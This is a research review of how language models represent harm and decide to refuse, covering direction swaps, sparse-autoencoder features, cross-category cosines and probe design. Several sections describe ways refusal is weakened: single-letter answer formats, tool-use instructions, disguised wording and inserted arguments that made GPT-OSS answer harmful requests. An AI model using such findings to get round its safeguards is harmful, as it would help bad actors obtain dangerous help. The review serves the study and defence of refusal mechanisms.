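Anything that influences the refusal has to pass through the last prompt token, where the activations have few effective dimensions. Reblitz-Richardson traced which parts of OLMo-3-7B write the refusal direction there. Attention heads, the components that copy information from one token to another, contributed most of it, and MLPs contributed 38%. The most influential head accounted for 11.7% of the heads' refusal-specific contribution, and the top 67 heads together accounted for 80%. None of the top ten heads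 mainly carried the harm direction, so no single component passes a harm signal directly to the refusal decision.

Reblitz-Richardson also defined a judgment direction at this token, from the difference between activations that precede approving and disapproving answers to moral questions. Its cosine with the refusal direction was 0.10 on OLMo-3, 0.08 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.32 on Qwen2.5-7B. Activations at this token vary along so few dimensions that unrelated directions can reach cosines of 0.4 to 0.5 by chance, so none of these values is evidence of a link between refusal and moral judgment. They don't rule one out either, since both decisions could use the same information from earlier in the prompt. Testing this requires changing that information and observing which decisions change.

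### Swapping moral content between matched requests

Reblitz-Richardson did this on OLMo-3 with matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests, like the pair about an employer's money. The experiment compares how much moral content affects refusal with how much it affects moral judgment:

1. The model processes both requests in a pair, and the researcher records the activations.
2. The researcher replaces activations from one request with those from the other and measures how far the last prompt token moves along the refusal direction and along the judgment direction. This is the full effect.
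3. The researcher repeats the swap but replaces only the part of the activations that lies in a "moral subspace", a small set of directions that separate morally loaded texts from neutral ones.
4. Dividing the restricted effect by the full effect gives the fraction that the moral subspace reproduces.

If $P_k$ keeps only the $k$ strongest directions of the moral subspace, a restricted swap from request $a$ to request $b$ changes the activations to

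$$h' = h_a + P_k(h_b - h_a)$$

and the fraction reproduced for a readout $r$, either refusal or judgment, is

$$R_r(k) = \frac{\text{change in } r \text{ when only the part in } P_k \text{ is swapped}}{\text{change in } r \text{ when everything is swapped}}$$

The moral directions came from pairs of short texts. In one illustrative pair, a driver stops to help a fallen cyclist in the moral version and slows down behind a cyclist at a traffic light in the neutral one. Reblitz-Richardson widened the subspace from 1 direction to 16 and pooled 42 request pairs for the refusal results:

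| Moral directions swapped | Fraction reproduced, judgment | Fraction reproduced, refusal (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.03 (−0.01 to 0.07) |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.27 (0.14 to 0.48) |
| 8 | 0.59 | 0.22 (0.11 to 0.40) |
| 16 | 0.66 | 0.24 (0.13 to 0.41) |

Random directions reproduced almost nothing at any size. Each wider slice of moral content moved judgment further, while refusal stopped gaining after three directions. Swapping only the harm direction reproduced 0.33 of the refusal effect, about as much as all 16 moral directions together. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that refusal in OLMo-3 depends on the model's recognition of harm and ignores most of the other moral content that its judgments use. One formula with a single fitted number describes the refusal results closely:

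$$R_{\text{refusal}}(k) \approx \min\big(0.25,\; R_{\text{judgment}}(k)\big)$$

The statistical evidence is weaker than the curves suggest. The estimated difference between judgment and refusal on the pooled pairs was 0.21, with a 95% interval from −0.07 to 0.39, which includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson estimates that it would take about 140 pairs to determine whether the difference is real. The argument therefore rests on the shape of the refusal curve, which levels off in both the original 23 pairs and the 19 added later. But the judgment figures come from the same set of pairs in every run, so the replication didn't test whether judgment would keep rising on new examples.

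Refusal may depend on more than harm. If the harm direction reproduces a third of the effect, most of the difference between the two requests that affects refusal lies elsewhere. About 76% of the effect came from outside the 16 moral directions. Some of that comes from the harm direction itself, which lies partly outside the moral subspace, but the experiment doesn't identify the rest. It could include further information about harm, or consist of topics and phrases that safety training associated with refusal.

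Another intervention suggests that refusal and judgment may not be fully separate. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the judgment direction from OLMo-3's activations, the refusal rate on 100 harmful requests rose from 62% to 74%. Removing any of five random directions changed no decisions. The judgment direction may affect refusal, or it may overlap with part of the refusal mechanism that the refusal direction doesn't capture.

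### Differences between model families

Reblitz-Richardson ran similar swaps on Llama-3.1-8B and found a different pattern. At layer 12, the moral subspace reproduced 0.85 of the effect on refusal and 0.79 of the effect on judgment. Refusal therefore appeared to depend on moral content as broadly as judgment did. The harm direction alone reproduced 0.59 and made up only 3.6% of the moral directions that drove refusal, weighted by their influence.

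At layer 16, the layer used in the main OLMo-3 experiment, swapping harmful content into a request moved Llama's activations towards refusal, but swapping it out had no clear effect. At layers 8, 12 and 14, swapping it out did move them away from refusal. Reblitz-Richardson infers that Llama's refusal is determined before layer 16 and that a later swap comes too late to undo it, so layer 12 gives the fairer comparison.

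The contrast with OLMo-3 is smaller at layer 12, however. OLMo-3 scored 0.43 for refusal and 0.53 for judgment there, a gap of 0.10, compared with 0.42 at layer 16 with 16 directions. The moral subspace still reproduces clearly more of the refusal effect in Llama (0.85) than in OLMo-3 (0.43). But layer 12 is close to where Chua and colleagues found Llama's harm and refusal directions most alike, so the result may not hold at layers where those directions are less alike.

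Removing the refusal direction gives further evidence that the model families differ. In Llama, removing it lowered accuracy on 48 moral judgment questions from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions of the same size left accuracy near 75%. In OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5, accuracy stayed within the range seen when random directions were removed. This is what one would expect if Llama's refusal direction carries moral content that the model also needs to make these judgments.

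Qwen2.5-7B falls in between. The moral subspace reproduced 0.54 of the refusal effect, while the harm direction alone reproduced 0.38, so refusal seems to depend on more than one harm cue. The gap between refusal and judgment was 0.12, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.25 on 19 pairs, and Reblitz-Richardson treats the result as unresolved.

For GPT-OSS-20B, the evidence that refusal draws on harm recognition is only correlational, because no swap experiment tested whether changing the harm signal changes the refusal. Within the model's written reasoning, its refusal direction partly overlapped with the harm direction but had a cosine of only 0.13 with the rest of the moral subspace. The model's reasoning clearly affects whether it refuses, though. When Reblitz-Richardson inserted an argument that a harmless request was dangerous, GPT-OSS refused all 7 requests tested. An argument that a harmful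 request was legitimate made it answer 6 of 10, and 5 of 10 when repeated.

All of these comparisons come from one author's preprint. The four models also differ in size, training data and method, so the study can't show what makes refusal depend on a narrow or a broad set of signals.

### Harm features that feed refusal features

Sparse autoencoders give more direct evidence that harm signals drive refusal signals. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features out of many thousands. Each feature has its own direction and often responds to recognisable content, such as words about weapons. Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) applied existing autoencoders to Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*.

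They took seven categories of harmful request from a dataset called CatQA and searched each category for the 20 features with the most influence on refusal. Some features appeared in all seven lists: 7 in Gemma and 10 in Llama. The group treated these shared features as refusal features and the remaining ones as harm features. They then reversed the harm features, multiplying their activations by −3, and measured how far the refusal features fell at the template tokens that close the prompt:

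| Model | Fall in refusal features, harm features reversed | Fall in refusal features, random features reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 48% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51% | 19% |

The probability that the reply would start with "I", as in "I cannot help", also fell, by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama. The random set contained 100 times as many features as the harm set, so simply disturbing the model doesn't explain the effect.

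In an earlier test in the same paper, the researchers changed either the harm features or the refusal features while holding the other group at its original values. With the refusal features held fixed, changing Llama's harm features did little to stop refusals, so the harm features seem to affect refusal mostly through the refusal features. In Gemma, changing the harm features alone had more effect, and the researchers suggest that these features may also influence the reply directly.

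A model can also fail to refuse when its harm signal is largely intact. Yeo and colleagues compared plainly worded harmful requests, which the models refused, with disguised versions, which they answered. In Llama, the refusal features were 40% less active on the disguised versions, but the harm features were only 10% less active. In Gemma, the drops were 73% and 49%, so the disguise also weakened the model's recognition of harm.

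These experiments show that harm features can drive refusal, but not how much harm information is left out of the refusal decision. The search covered only the ten features per layer that pointed most closely along the refusal direction, which excluded any harm feature with a very different direction. The labels are also indirect, since a feature counted as "harm" because it was missing from at least one category's list. The experiments also included only categories that the model refused more than 80% of the time, which left out four of CatQA's eleven. Those four might have shown what happens when a category's harm features are only weakly connected to refusal.

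### When refusal changes and the content does not

A question's format can change whether a model refuses it, even when the harmful content is the same. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* tested this with questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons knowledge from the WMDP benchmark, presenting each one both as a multiple-choice item and as an open question without the options. Llama-3.1-8B often refused the open version but almost never refused the multiple-choice version. In multiple-choice form, it answered the questions it usually refused as open questions about as accurately as those it never refused.

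The researchers then varied the instructions around the multiple-choice items. On questions that Llama usually refused when they were open-ended, the probability that its reply would begin with a refusal fell from about 0.5 to about 0.05 when the researchers added an instruction to reply with a single letter. The answer options were present in both cases, so the instruction caused the drop.

Part of this effect is expected, because a model that has to answer with a letter is unlikely to begin with "I". But the refusal signal inside the model was also weaker. At layer 11, Llama's activations on the open questions it usually refused had a cosine similarity of 0.11 to 0.12 with the refusal direction. For the multiple-choice versions, the similarity was about 0.035, close to the 0.03 for harmless prompts.

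The researchers attribute the change to choosing a letter competing with refusing. When they disabled the ten attention heads that contributed most to the answer letters, the probability of a refusal opening rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while disabling random heads had little effect. This supports some competition, but the probability stayed far below the original 0.5. The disabled heads were in layers 24 to 31, and the refusal signal was already weak at layer 11, so most of the suppression probably starts earlier. On Qwen3-8B, disabling such heads did not restore refusal at all.

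The study measured only the refusal direction, so the letter instruction might have weakened the model's recognition of harm as well. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, measured both signals. They gave eight open models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, the same harmful requests in ordinary chat and in a setting where the model could call software tools. Telling the models to use the tools lowered refusal rates by between 15.5 and 84.4 percentage points. The largest fall was in Llama-3.1-8B:

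| Setting | Refusal rate, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 94.1% |
| System prompt describes an agent, no tools available | 96.3% |
| Same prompt, tools available, instruction to reply in text | 39.5% |
| Tools available, instruction to call one | 9.6% |

Harm remained easy to read from the activations in both settings, but at the same level of the harm signal, the models were less likely to refuse when they had tools. Rodríguez and colleagues describe this as a higher threshold for refusal. The harm signal also changed somewhat. In all seven models tested for this, partly different neurons contributed to it in the two settings.

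Language has a similar effect in a multilingual model studied in *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026). The model detected harm in its middle layers, where the activations carried much less information about the prompt's language. Refusal appeared in later layers and varied between languages. The activation change that accompanied refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction at every layer, with cosines of at most 0.10. A model can therefore recognise harm in several languages and still refuse much less reliably in some of them.

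### Predictions for an unseen category

The same could happen with kinds of harm. In a simple model, refusal depends on the part of a new category's harm direction, $\mu_c - \mu_0$, that lies in some set of directions, kept by a projection $P$. The model refuses the average prompt if

$$w^\top P(\mu_c - \mu_0) > \tau$$

where $w$ says how strongly each direction counts towards refusal and $\tau$ is the threshold.

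Suppose the refusal threshold is 4. Harmful fraud prompts shift the activations by 6 along the general harm direction, so the model refuses them. Harmful privacy prompts shift them by only 2 along that direction, but by 5 along a second direction that encodes moral content about betrayed trust. If refusal depends only on the general harm direction, the privacy prompts score 2 and the model answers them. If refusal depends on the sum of the two shifts, they score 7 and the model refuses. A harm probe that had learned both directions could detect the privacy prompts in either case.

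A model whose refusals depend on a narrow harm cue should therefore miss new harms that lack the cue, and one whose refusals draw on broader moral content should miss fewer. Reblitz-Richardson's results suggest that OLMo-3 is closer to the narrow case and Llama-3.1 to the broad one. A model of the broad kind may also be more likely to refuse harmless requests about morally loaded subjects, because these could move its activations towards refusal too.

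None of these studies tests this prediction. Reblitz-Richardson varied the amount of moral content in the swap but not the kind of harm in the request, and breadth across fables and everyday moral choices may not extend to fraud, hate speech and privacy violations. Yeo and colleagues compared harm categories, but only ones that the models already refused reliably.

Comparing OLMo-3 with Llama on a new category wouldn't show what refusal depends on either, because OLMo-3 would probably refuse less on almost any category regardless. On requests at five levels of harm, from planning a household budget to laundering money, OLMo-3 refused only about 17% even at the top level. Llama refused 9 out of 10 harmful requests in its own baseline.

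A better test would train two versions of one model on the same refusal data, with one version also trained to use broader moral content when deciding whether to refuse. The training data for both would omit the same harm category, and the researchers would adjust the two versions so that their refusal rates matched on familiar harms and on harmless prompts. They would then compare refusal rates on the omitted category and check with a probe that both versions recognised the harm. Without that check, a low refusal rate could mean either that the model failed to recognise the new harm or that it recognised the harm and answered anyway.

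## How much do harm and refusal directions differ between harm categories?

The angles in the fraud and privacy example were invented, but Zhao and colleagues measured real ones on CatQA, whose 11 categories range from hate speech and fraud to political campaigning. They computed a harm direction and a refusal direction for each category, then averaged each direction's cosine similarity with the matching directions for the other ten categories. On Qwen2-7B, the harm direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine similarity of 0.6 with the other harm directions, while the category's refusal direction averaged 0.89 with the other refusal directions.

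The other categories followed the same pattern, so harm directions differ more between categories than refusal directions do. Harm directions are more alike across categories in Llama-2 than in Qwen2 or Llama-3. Zhao's group suggests that more capable models distinguish more finely between kinds of harm, but three models are too few to separate the effect of capability from that of other differences in training.

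Token position may explain some of the difference between 0.6 and 0.89, since activations vary along fewer dimensions at the last prompt token than at the last instruction token. But 0.89 is far above what unrelated directions can reach by chance at the last prompt token, which is 0.4 to 0.5 according to Reblitz-Richardson.

### Steering hate prompts with other categories' directions

Zhao's group also tested whether the differences between harm directions affect the model's judgment. They ran the reply-inversion test on harmful requests from the hate category, subtracted a harm direction and counted how often Qwen2 answered "No" instead of "Certainly". The figures are for the layer where each direction worked best:

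| Harm direction subtracted | Answers of "No" |
|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 100% |
| Adult content | 100% |
| Average over all categories | 52% |
| Political campaigning | 32% |

The adult-content direction worked as well on hate requests as the hate direction did. The average direction did much worse, even though hate was one of the categories in the average. This may be partly because Zhao's group steers with unscaled directions, and averaging vectors that point in different directions gives a shorter vector. If all 11 directions had the same length and cosines of 0.6 with one another, their average would be 80% as long as a single direction, and its component along the hate direction would be 64% as long.

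The weak result for political campaigning may be due more to how CatQA defines the category than to how the model represents harm. The category covers lobbying, activism and partisan commentary as well as misinformation, and many requests in it are harmless. A direction computed from these requests may mostly encode politics as a topic. The experiment also covers only one model and one target category, and it has no random directions for comparison.

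### The effect of a shared harmless set

Zhao's group appears to have subtracted the same harmless mean from every category's harmful mean. Doing so can make the directions look more alike than they are. The harmless mean comes from a limited sample, so it contains some sampling error, and the same error enters every direction. If $\varepsilon_c$ is the error in the mean for category $c$ and $\varepsilon_0$ is the error in the harmless mean, the measured direction is

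$$\hat{d}_c = (\mu_c - \mu_0) + \varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_0$$

If none of the harmful groups really differed from the harmless one, each measured direction would be just $\varepsilon_c - \varepsilon_0$. With groups of equal size, any two of these directions would have a cosine of about 0.5, because the shared error $\varepsilon_0$ contributes half of each direction's squared length.

Sampling error shrinks with larger samples, and a few dozen prompts seem to be enough. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* repeatedly drew 32 prompts that call for refusal and 32 harmless ones, and computed a refusal direction from each draw. For each type of refusal, the directions from different draws had average cosines of 0.97 to 0.99. Sampling error therefore made up only about 1% to 3% of each direction's squared length, too little to produce a cosine of 0.6 or 0.89 between categories.

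A consistent difference in style is a bigger concern, because larger samples don't remove it. If the harmful requests in CatQA are worded differently from the harmless prompts, every category's direction contains that difference, and the cosines rise for a reason unrelated to harm. This could make both of Zhao's averages too high. Comparing each category with its own harmless prompts, matched in topic and wording, would fix the problem.

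### The shared part of a direction and a probe's margin

A simple model can turn the cosines into predictions about transfer. Suppose that each category's direction is the sum of a part $g$ common to all categories and a residual $r_c$ of its own:

$$v_c = g + r_c$$

Suppose also that the residuals have equal lengths and are perpendicular to $g$ and to one another. The cosine between any two categories $c$ and $k$ is then

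$$\cos(v_c, v_k) = \frac{\lVert g \rVert^2}{\lVert g \rVert^2 + \lVert r \rVert^2} = f$$

where $\lVert r \rVert$ is the common length of the residuals and $f$ is the shared fraction of a direction's squared length. A cosine of 0.6 would mean that categories share 60% of it, and a cosine of 0.89 would mean that they share 89%.

A probe trained on $K$ categories roughly uses the average of their directions, in which the residuals partly cancel. On a new category, the gap between the probe's average scores for harmful and harmless prompts, as a fraction of the gap along that category's own direction (the largest possible), is

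$$\frac{f}{\sqrt{f + (1-f)/K}}$$

The two cosines then give the following predictions:

| Training categories | Gap on a new category, $f = 0.6$ (harm) | Gap on a new category, $f = 0.89$ (refusal) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 89% |
| 5 | 73% | 93% |
| 10 | 75% | 94% |
| Unlimited | 77% | 94% |

With ten training categories, the harm probe would keep 80% of the largest possible gap on its training categories and 75% on the new category. With one training category, it would keep 100% on that category and 60% on the new one. If the designer set the threshold halfway between the harmless mean and the mean for harmful prompts from the training categories, the threshold with one training category would be 50%. The average harmful prompt from the new category would exceed it by only 10 percentage points, and many individual prompts would fall below it. With ten training categories, the threshold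 would be 40%, and the average harmful prompt from the new category would exceed it by 35 points.

The refusal column applies only to prompts that the model refuses, because accepted ones may barely move along the refusal direction.

The model is an idealisation, and Zhao's steering results contradict it. It assumes that the residuals are perpendicular and equally long, which would make every other category's harm direction work equally well on hate requests. The adult content direction reached 100% and the political campaigning direction 32%. Some categories are more closely related than others, which an average cosine of 0.6 doesn't show. A harm probe should therefore transfer to a new category better than the table predicts if its training data includes a closely related category, and worse if it doesn't.

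### Category residuals in matched pairs

Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, gave each category its own harmless prompts by writing pairs of requests with nearly the same topic and wording but different intent. In one pair, the harmful request asks for a plan for a hidden indoor operation to grow illegal cannabis, and in the harmless version the crop is tomatoes. They wrote 100 pairs for each of CatQA's 11 categories, with 20 from each of five subcategories, and another 100 pairs spread over all categories.

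They tested Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and kept a pair only if the model refused the harmful request and answered the harmless one. Harm and refusal therefore always occurred together, so the resulting vectors could reflect either one. The group calls them harm directions because they come from the last instruction token, where Zhao's group had found a representation of harm.

Each category's pairs gave a direction $v_c$, and the mixed set gave a general harm direction $v_g$. Park and colleagues then removed the general component to get the category residual:

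$$r_c = v_c - (v_c \cdot \hat{v}_g)\,\hat{v}_g$$

where $\hat{v}_g$ is $v_g$ scaled to length 1. The residual is perpendicular to the general harm direction at that layer. If all the harm information lay in the general direction, the residual would encode only what the category is about, and adding it to a harmless request shouldn't make the request seem harmful.

The group tested this on 100 harmless prompts with the reply-inversion question. In all three models, the residuals for hate and adult content changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly" far more often than the others. The residuals for child abuse, physical harm, illegal activity and privacy violation had smaller effects, and those for malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and financial advice had little or none. Some kinds of harm therefore have a component that the general direction does not capture.

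Hate and adult content are also the two categories whose directions worked equally well on hate requests in Zhao's experiment. This may be because both mostly involve offensive text, while many of the other categories involve help with a harmful act. A general direction pooled over all 11 categories would then mainly reflect help with harmful acts, and much of the harm in hate and adult content would remain in their residuals. These two residuals would therefore partly overlap, contrary to the idealised model.

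The experiment doesn't show how much the residuals matter on ordinary prompts, because Park and colleagues rescaled every residual to the same fraction of the general direction's length. A category with a tiny natural residual was therefore tested at the same strength as one with a large residual. The fraction was 25% in Gemma and Llama and 60% in Qwen, where 25% had little effect. The test included no random directions, but the categories whose residuals changed few answers provide a partial control, since those residuals were as long as the others.

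### Harm judgments and refusals from the same residual

Park's group next added the residuals to harmless requests without the question about harm and counted refusals. They ranked the 11 categories by each effect and compared the rankings between models, using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated:

| Models compared | Ranking by harm judgments | Ranking by refusals |
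|---|---|---|
| Gemma and Llama | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Gemma and Qwen | 0.92 | 0.75 |
| Llama and Qwen | 0.89 | 0.59 |

Largely the same residuals make a request seem harmful in each model, but the ones that cause refusal vary more between models. For example, the adult-content residual caused the most refusals in Gemma and Qwen but ranked fifth in Llama. This fits the earlier evidence that model families differ in how refusal depends on harm information.

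The evidence for a real difference between the two columns is modest. With 11 categories, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0 to 0.88 for the correlation of 0.59, and about 0.62 to 0.97 for the correlation of 0.89. Refusals were also rare in at least one model, which makes rankings based on their counts noisy. However, the results held on a separate set of 100 harmless prompts.

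Within each model, the residuals that caused more harm judgments generally caused more refusals too, with rank correlations of 0.94 in Gemma, 0.81 in Llama and 0.82 in Qwen. Qwen also had a striking exception:

| Residual added to Qwen2.5-7B | Increase in "could cause harm" answers | Refusals caused |
|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 60.6 percentage points | 1.0% |
| Illegal activity | 5.1 percentage points | 7.1% |

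The percentages match counts out of 99 prompts, so the hate residual caused about 1 refusal and the illegal-activity residual about 7. Those are too few to establish that illegal activity causes more refusals than hate. The evidence that hate affects harm judgments more than refusals is much stronger, because the same residual changed the harm judgment on roughly 60 prompts and caused a refusal on about one. A signal can therefore make Qwen judge a request harmful without making it refuse.

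The group also steered different tokens in the two tests. For harm judgments, they steered only the request's tokens, while for refusals they steered the template's closing tokens as well. This difference doesn't easily explain the result, because steering the extra tokens should have made refusals easier to cause.

### How later layers convert a residual into general harm

A residual is perpendicular to the general harm direction only at the layer where researchers compute it. To see how later layers process a residual, Park and colleagues added it to the last instruction token of a harmless prompt at one layer, then measured the cosine between the activations and the general harm direction at every later layer. Most residuals raised this cosine more than random directions that were also perpendicular to general harm. The effect was typically largest when they added the residual at a middle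 or later layer, and it grew with steering strength.

The model's later layers therefore convert some category-specific information into a signal along the general harm direction. The idealised model omits this conversion because it assumes that a probe on the general direction can't detect the residual. If the conversion also happens on ordinary prompts, a general probe in a later layer could detect harms that one in an earlier layer would miss. It is uncertain whether it does, because the clearest results came from adding a residual 60% as long as the whole activation, which may be far more than an ordinary harmful prompt contains.

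Park and colleagues acknowledge that different kinds of harm share a substantial part of their representation, citing *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing*, the 2025 study with 55 separate probes. Their own paper reports the effects of steering rather than cosines between categories, so it has no matched-pair figure to compare with Zhao's 0.6.

### Refusals for harm and for other reasons

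*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found typical cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 between the directions for 11 types of refusal in Gemma-2-9B. These are lower than the average cosine of 0.89, but four of the 11 types have nothing to do with harm. Those four come from CoCoNot, a dataset of requests that a model shouldn't simply fulfil, and cover requests that treat the model as a person, requests beyond its abilities, incomplete requests, and questions with no definite answer.

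Grouping the published cosines by type removes most of the conflict. In this table, "the four harm types" are safety requests from CoCoNot and requests about hate, crime and inappropriate topics from SORRY-Bench:

| Refusal directions compared | Range of cosines |
|---|---|
| The four harm types with one another | 0.81 to 0.92 |
| The four harm types with harmful WildGuardMix prompts | 0.65 to 0.73 |
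| The four harm types with the four types unrelated to harm | 0.33 to 0.72 |
| Harmful WildGuardMix prompts with the four types unrelated to harm | 0.13 to 0.31 |

The range of 0.81 to 0.92 is close to Zhao's average of 0.89, even though the model, dataset and exact token position differ. The low cosines mostly come from comparing refusals of harmful requests with refusals of harmless but unanswerable ones. They show that directions near the end of the prompt can be almost perpendicular, so token position alone doesn't make refusal directions similar.

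The results for WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, suggest that a shared harmless set inflates cosines. The researchers took the harmless prompts for all these directions from WildGuardMix, so the directions computed from CoCoNot and SORRY-Bench prompts partly reflect a difference in source as well as content. The direction for the harmful WildGuardMix prompts should reflect much less of the source difference, because those prompts come from the same collection as the harmless ones. Its cosines with the other directions are lower, both for the harm types and for the types unrelated to harm.

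The WildGuardMix prompts may also cover a different mix of harms, so the inflation isn't certain. If it is real, the true similarity between refusal directions for different harms in Gemma could be nearer 0.7 than 0.9. Zhao's 0.89 could be too high for the same reason, because their harmful and harmless prompts also came from different datasets.

### Similar refusal rates, different wording

Despite these angles, adding any of the 11 directions at high strength made Gemma refuse at least 92% of harmful prompts and 93% of harmless ones. The researchers interpret this as many directions operating a single control for refusal. Part of the similarity is a ceiling effect, because strong enough steering makes the model refuse almost everything. At 60% of that strength, the directions unrelated to harm made the model refuse 47% to 71% of harmless prompts, while the others made it refuse 96% to 100%.

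The directions differ more clearly in the reasons the model gives for refusing. The researchers steered Gemma with each direction on 25 harmful prompts and used a language model to classify the refusals. With the direction from requests that treat the model as a person, every refusal cited the model's nature or lack of ability. With the crime direction, 88% cited safety or ethics. The pattern was weaker in Llama-3-8B, where the first direction most often produced refusals on safety grounds.

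Different topics could explain the different reasons. To test this, the researchers rewrote the harmful prompts used to find a safety direction, keeping their topics but making them call for a refusal based on the model's abilities. Steering with the direction from the rewritten prompts raised the number of such refusals from 6 to 26 out of 50. Two other rewritings of safety prompts had no such effect, so the direction seems to depend on the reason for refusing in some cases but not all.

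Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, examined the wording of refusals in the same model. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal the model's hidden instructions, another type unrelated to harm. Linear classifiers for the two types gave directions with a cosine of 0.252. This figure probably overstates the difference, because they fitted each classifier to only 10 prompts per group. Even for the same contrast, between harmful and neutral prompts, the classifier's direction had a cosine of only 0.68 with the difference in means.

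Their steering results are more informative. When they added the harmful-minus-neutral direction to requests for hidden instructions, Gemma still refused more than 80% of the time, but its wording changed. Safety words and phrases rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens, compared with 1.13 to 2.16 for random directions. Gemma stopped describing itself as a language model and began to warn that an answer could harm others. The count includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide", so part of the rise may reflect more formulaic refusals rather than more talk of harm.

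The reverse intervention had a much smaller effect. On harmful requests, adding the direction derived from requests for hidden instructions raised the rate of phrases such as "as an AI" from 0.21 to 2.75 per 100 tokens. The two directions therefore differ in strength, at least in their effect on wording. Steering strength doesn't explain the difference, because the vectors were of similar length.

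The two types of refusal also depend on partly different features inside the model. Khindkar and Povarova used a sparse autoencoder to switch off the 250 features most specific to harmful requests. Gemma's refusal rate on those requests fell from 100% to 55%, while it still refused every request for hidden instructions. When they switched off the features for hidden-instruction requests instead, refusals of those requests fell to 35%, while refusals of harmful requests stayed at 95%. The evaluation used at most 20 prompts of each type.

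### Information about the kind of harm at the last prompt token

The end of the prompt may still contain information about the kind of harm even when refusal directions are similar. In the idealised model, a cosine of 0.89 means that the category residual accounts for 11% of the squared length, so it is about a third as long as the whole direction ($\sqrt{0.11} \approx 0.33$). That could be enough for a classifier to tell categories apart.

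In Gemma, at the second-to-last prompt token, directions from different samples of the same type of refusal had cosines of at least 0.97, while directions for the four harm types had cosines of 0.81 to 0.92 with one another. The directions for different harm types therefore differ by more than sampling error, though differences between the source datasets may explain part of the gap. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* also found individual features at this position that respond to particular kinds of request, including harassment, threats and help with crimes.

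A classifier can also learn things other than refusal from the last prompt token. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on activations at that token to predict whether a model would refuse. For comparison, they tested an existing type of classifier that reads the same token but flags harmful prompts. Screening for harm with either this second classifier or a separate safety model flagged up to 77% of the JailbreakBench prompts that a model would have answered. JailbreakBench also contains harmless prompts, so some of these flags may be false alarms. The disagreement between harm flags and refusals therefore doesn't by itself prove that the token carries a harm signal independent of refusal.

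## Which signal does a probe trained on harmful and harmless prompts learn?

A probe learns whatever best separates the two groups of prompts in its training data. In most studies, the model refuses the harmful prompts and answers the harmless ones, so a probe can separate the groups by harm, by refusal or by a mixture of the two. The training set in *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) is typical. It has 100 harmless instructions from Alpaca and 100 harmful instructions from four benchmarks, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B refuses all the harmful ones. The model also refuses all 100 harmful instructions in the test set, so even a perfect test score wouldn't show which signal a probe had learned.

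The harmful and harmless prompts usually also differ in wording and subject matter, because the harmful ones come from a safety benchmark and the harmless ones from a general collection of instructions. A probe could therefore tell them apart without detecting either harm or refusal.

### An illustration with two features

A made-up example shows how a few mismatched prompts change what a probe learns. Suppose a model's activations contain only two features. The first, $h$, is +1 for a harmful prompt and −1 for a harmless one. The second, $r$, is +1 if the model refuses the prompt and −1 if it answers. The probe's inputs are these two features, each with independent noise of variance 0.25 added. Half of the prompts are harmful and half are harmless. Mismatched prompts, on which $h$ and $r$ have opposite signs, make up a fraction $p$ of each half.

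A linear discriminant is a standard kind of linear probe. In this example, it weights each feature by the gap between the feature's averages in the two classes, divided by the feature's variance within a class. If the labels record harm, the weights are

$$w_h = \frac{2}{0.25} = 8, \qquad w_r = \frac{2(1-2p)}{0.25 + 4p(1-p)}$$

Mismatched prompts lower the weight on refusal in two ways. They bring the two averages of $r$ closer together, which shrinks the gap from 2 to $2(1-2p)$, and they make $r$ vary within each class, which adds $4p(1-p)$ to its variance. The probe flags a prompt if the weighted sum of the two features is above zero. An accepted harmful prompt has $h = +1$ and $r = -1$, so its average score is $w_h - w_r$:

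| Mismatched prompts in training | Weight on harm | Weight on refusal | Average score, accepted harmful prompt | Accepted harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8 | 8 | 0 | 50% |
| 1% | 8 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 59% |
| 5% | 8 | 4.1 | 3.9 | 81% |
| 10% | 8 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 90% |

With no mismatched prompts, the two weights are equal and the probe does no better than chance on accepted harmful prompts, but it detects most of them once 10% of prompts are mismatched. If the labels record refusal instead of harm, the two weights swap. With 10% mismatched prompts, accepted harmful prompts then score −5.4 on average, and the probe detects only 10% of them.

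The equal weights in the first row depend on the two features being equally noisy. If the noise in the refusal feature had a variance of 0.1 instead of 0.25, its weight would be 20, and the probe would detect only about 5% of the harmful prompts that the model accepts, even though it was trained on harm labels. When the training data can't distinguish harm from refusal, the probe gives more weight to whichever feature is less noisy. The choice of token therefore affects what the probe learns, since evidence from Zhao and colleagues suggests that harm is clearer at the last instruction token and refusal at the last prompt token.

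A difference in means benefits less from mismatched prompts because it ignores variance. Its weights are 2 on harm and $2(1-2p)$ on refusal, where $p$ is the share of mismatched prompts. When 10% of prompts are mismatched, the refusal weight is 1.6, and the probe would catch only 62% of accepted harmful prompts. Probes may behave more like this in practice, since Mishra and colleagues found that probes trained on 100 prompts per class pointed almost exactly along the difference in means. The refusal weight falls to zero only when the harmful and harmless groups have the same share of refused prompts.

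### Errors in weak labels

The same example shows which errors in weak labels do the most damage. Suppose that 10% of the training prompts are mismatched and a smaller model supplies the labels:

| Labels | Share of labels that are wrong | Accepted harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|
| Correct harm labels | 0% | 90% |
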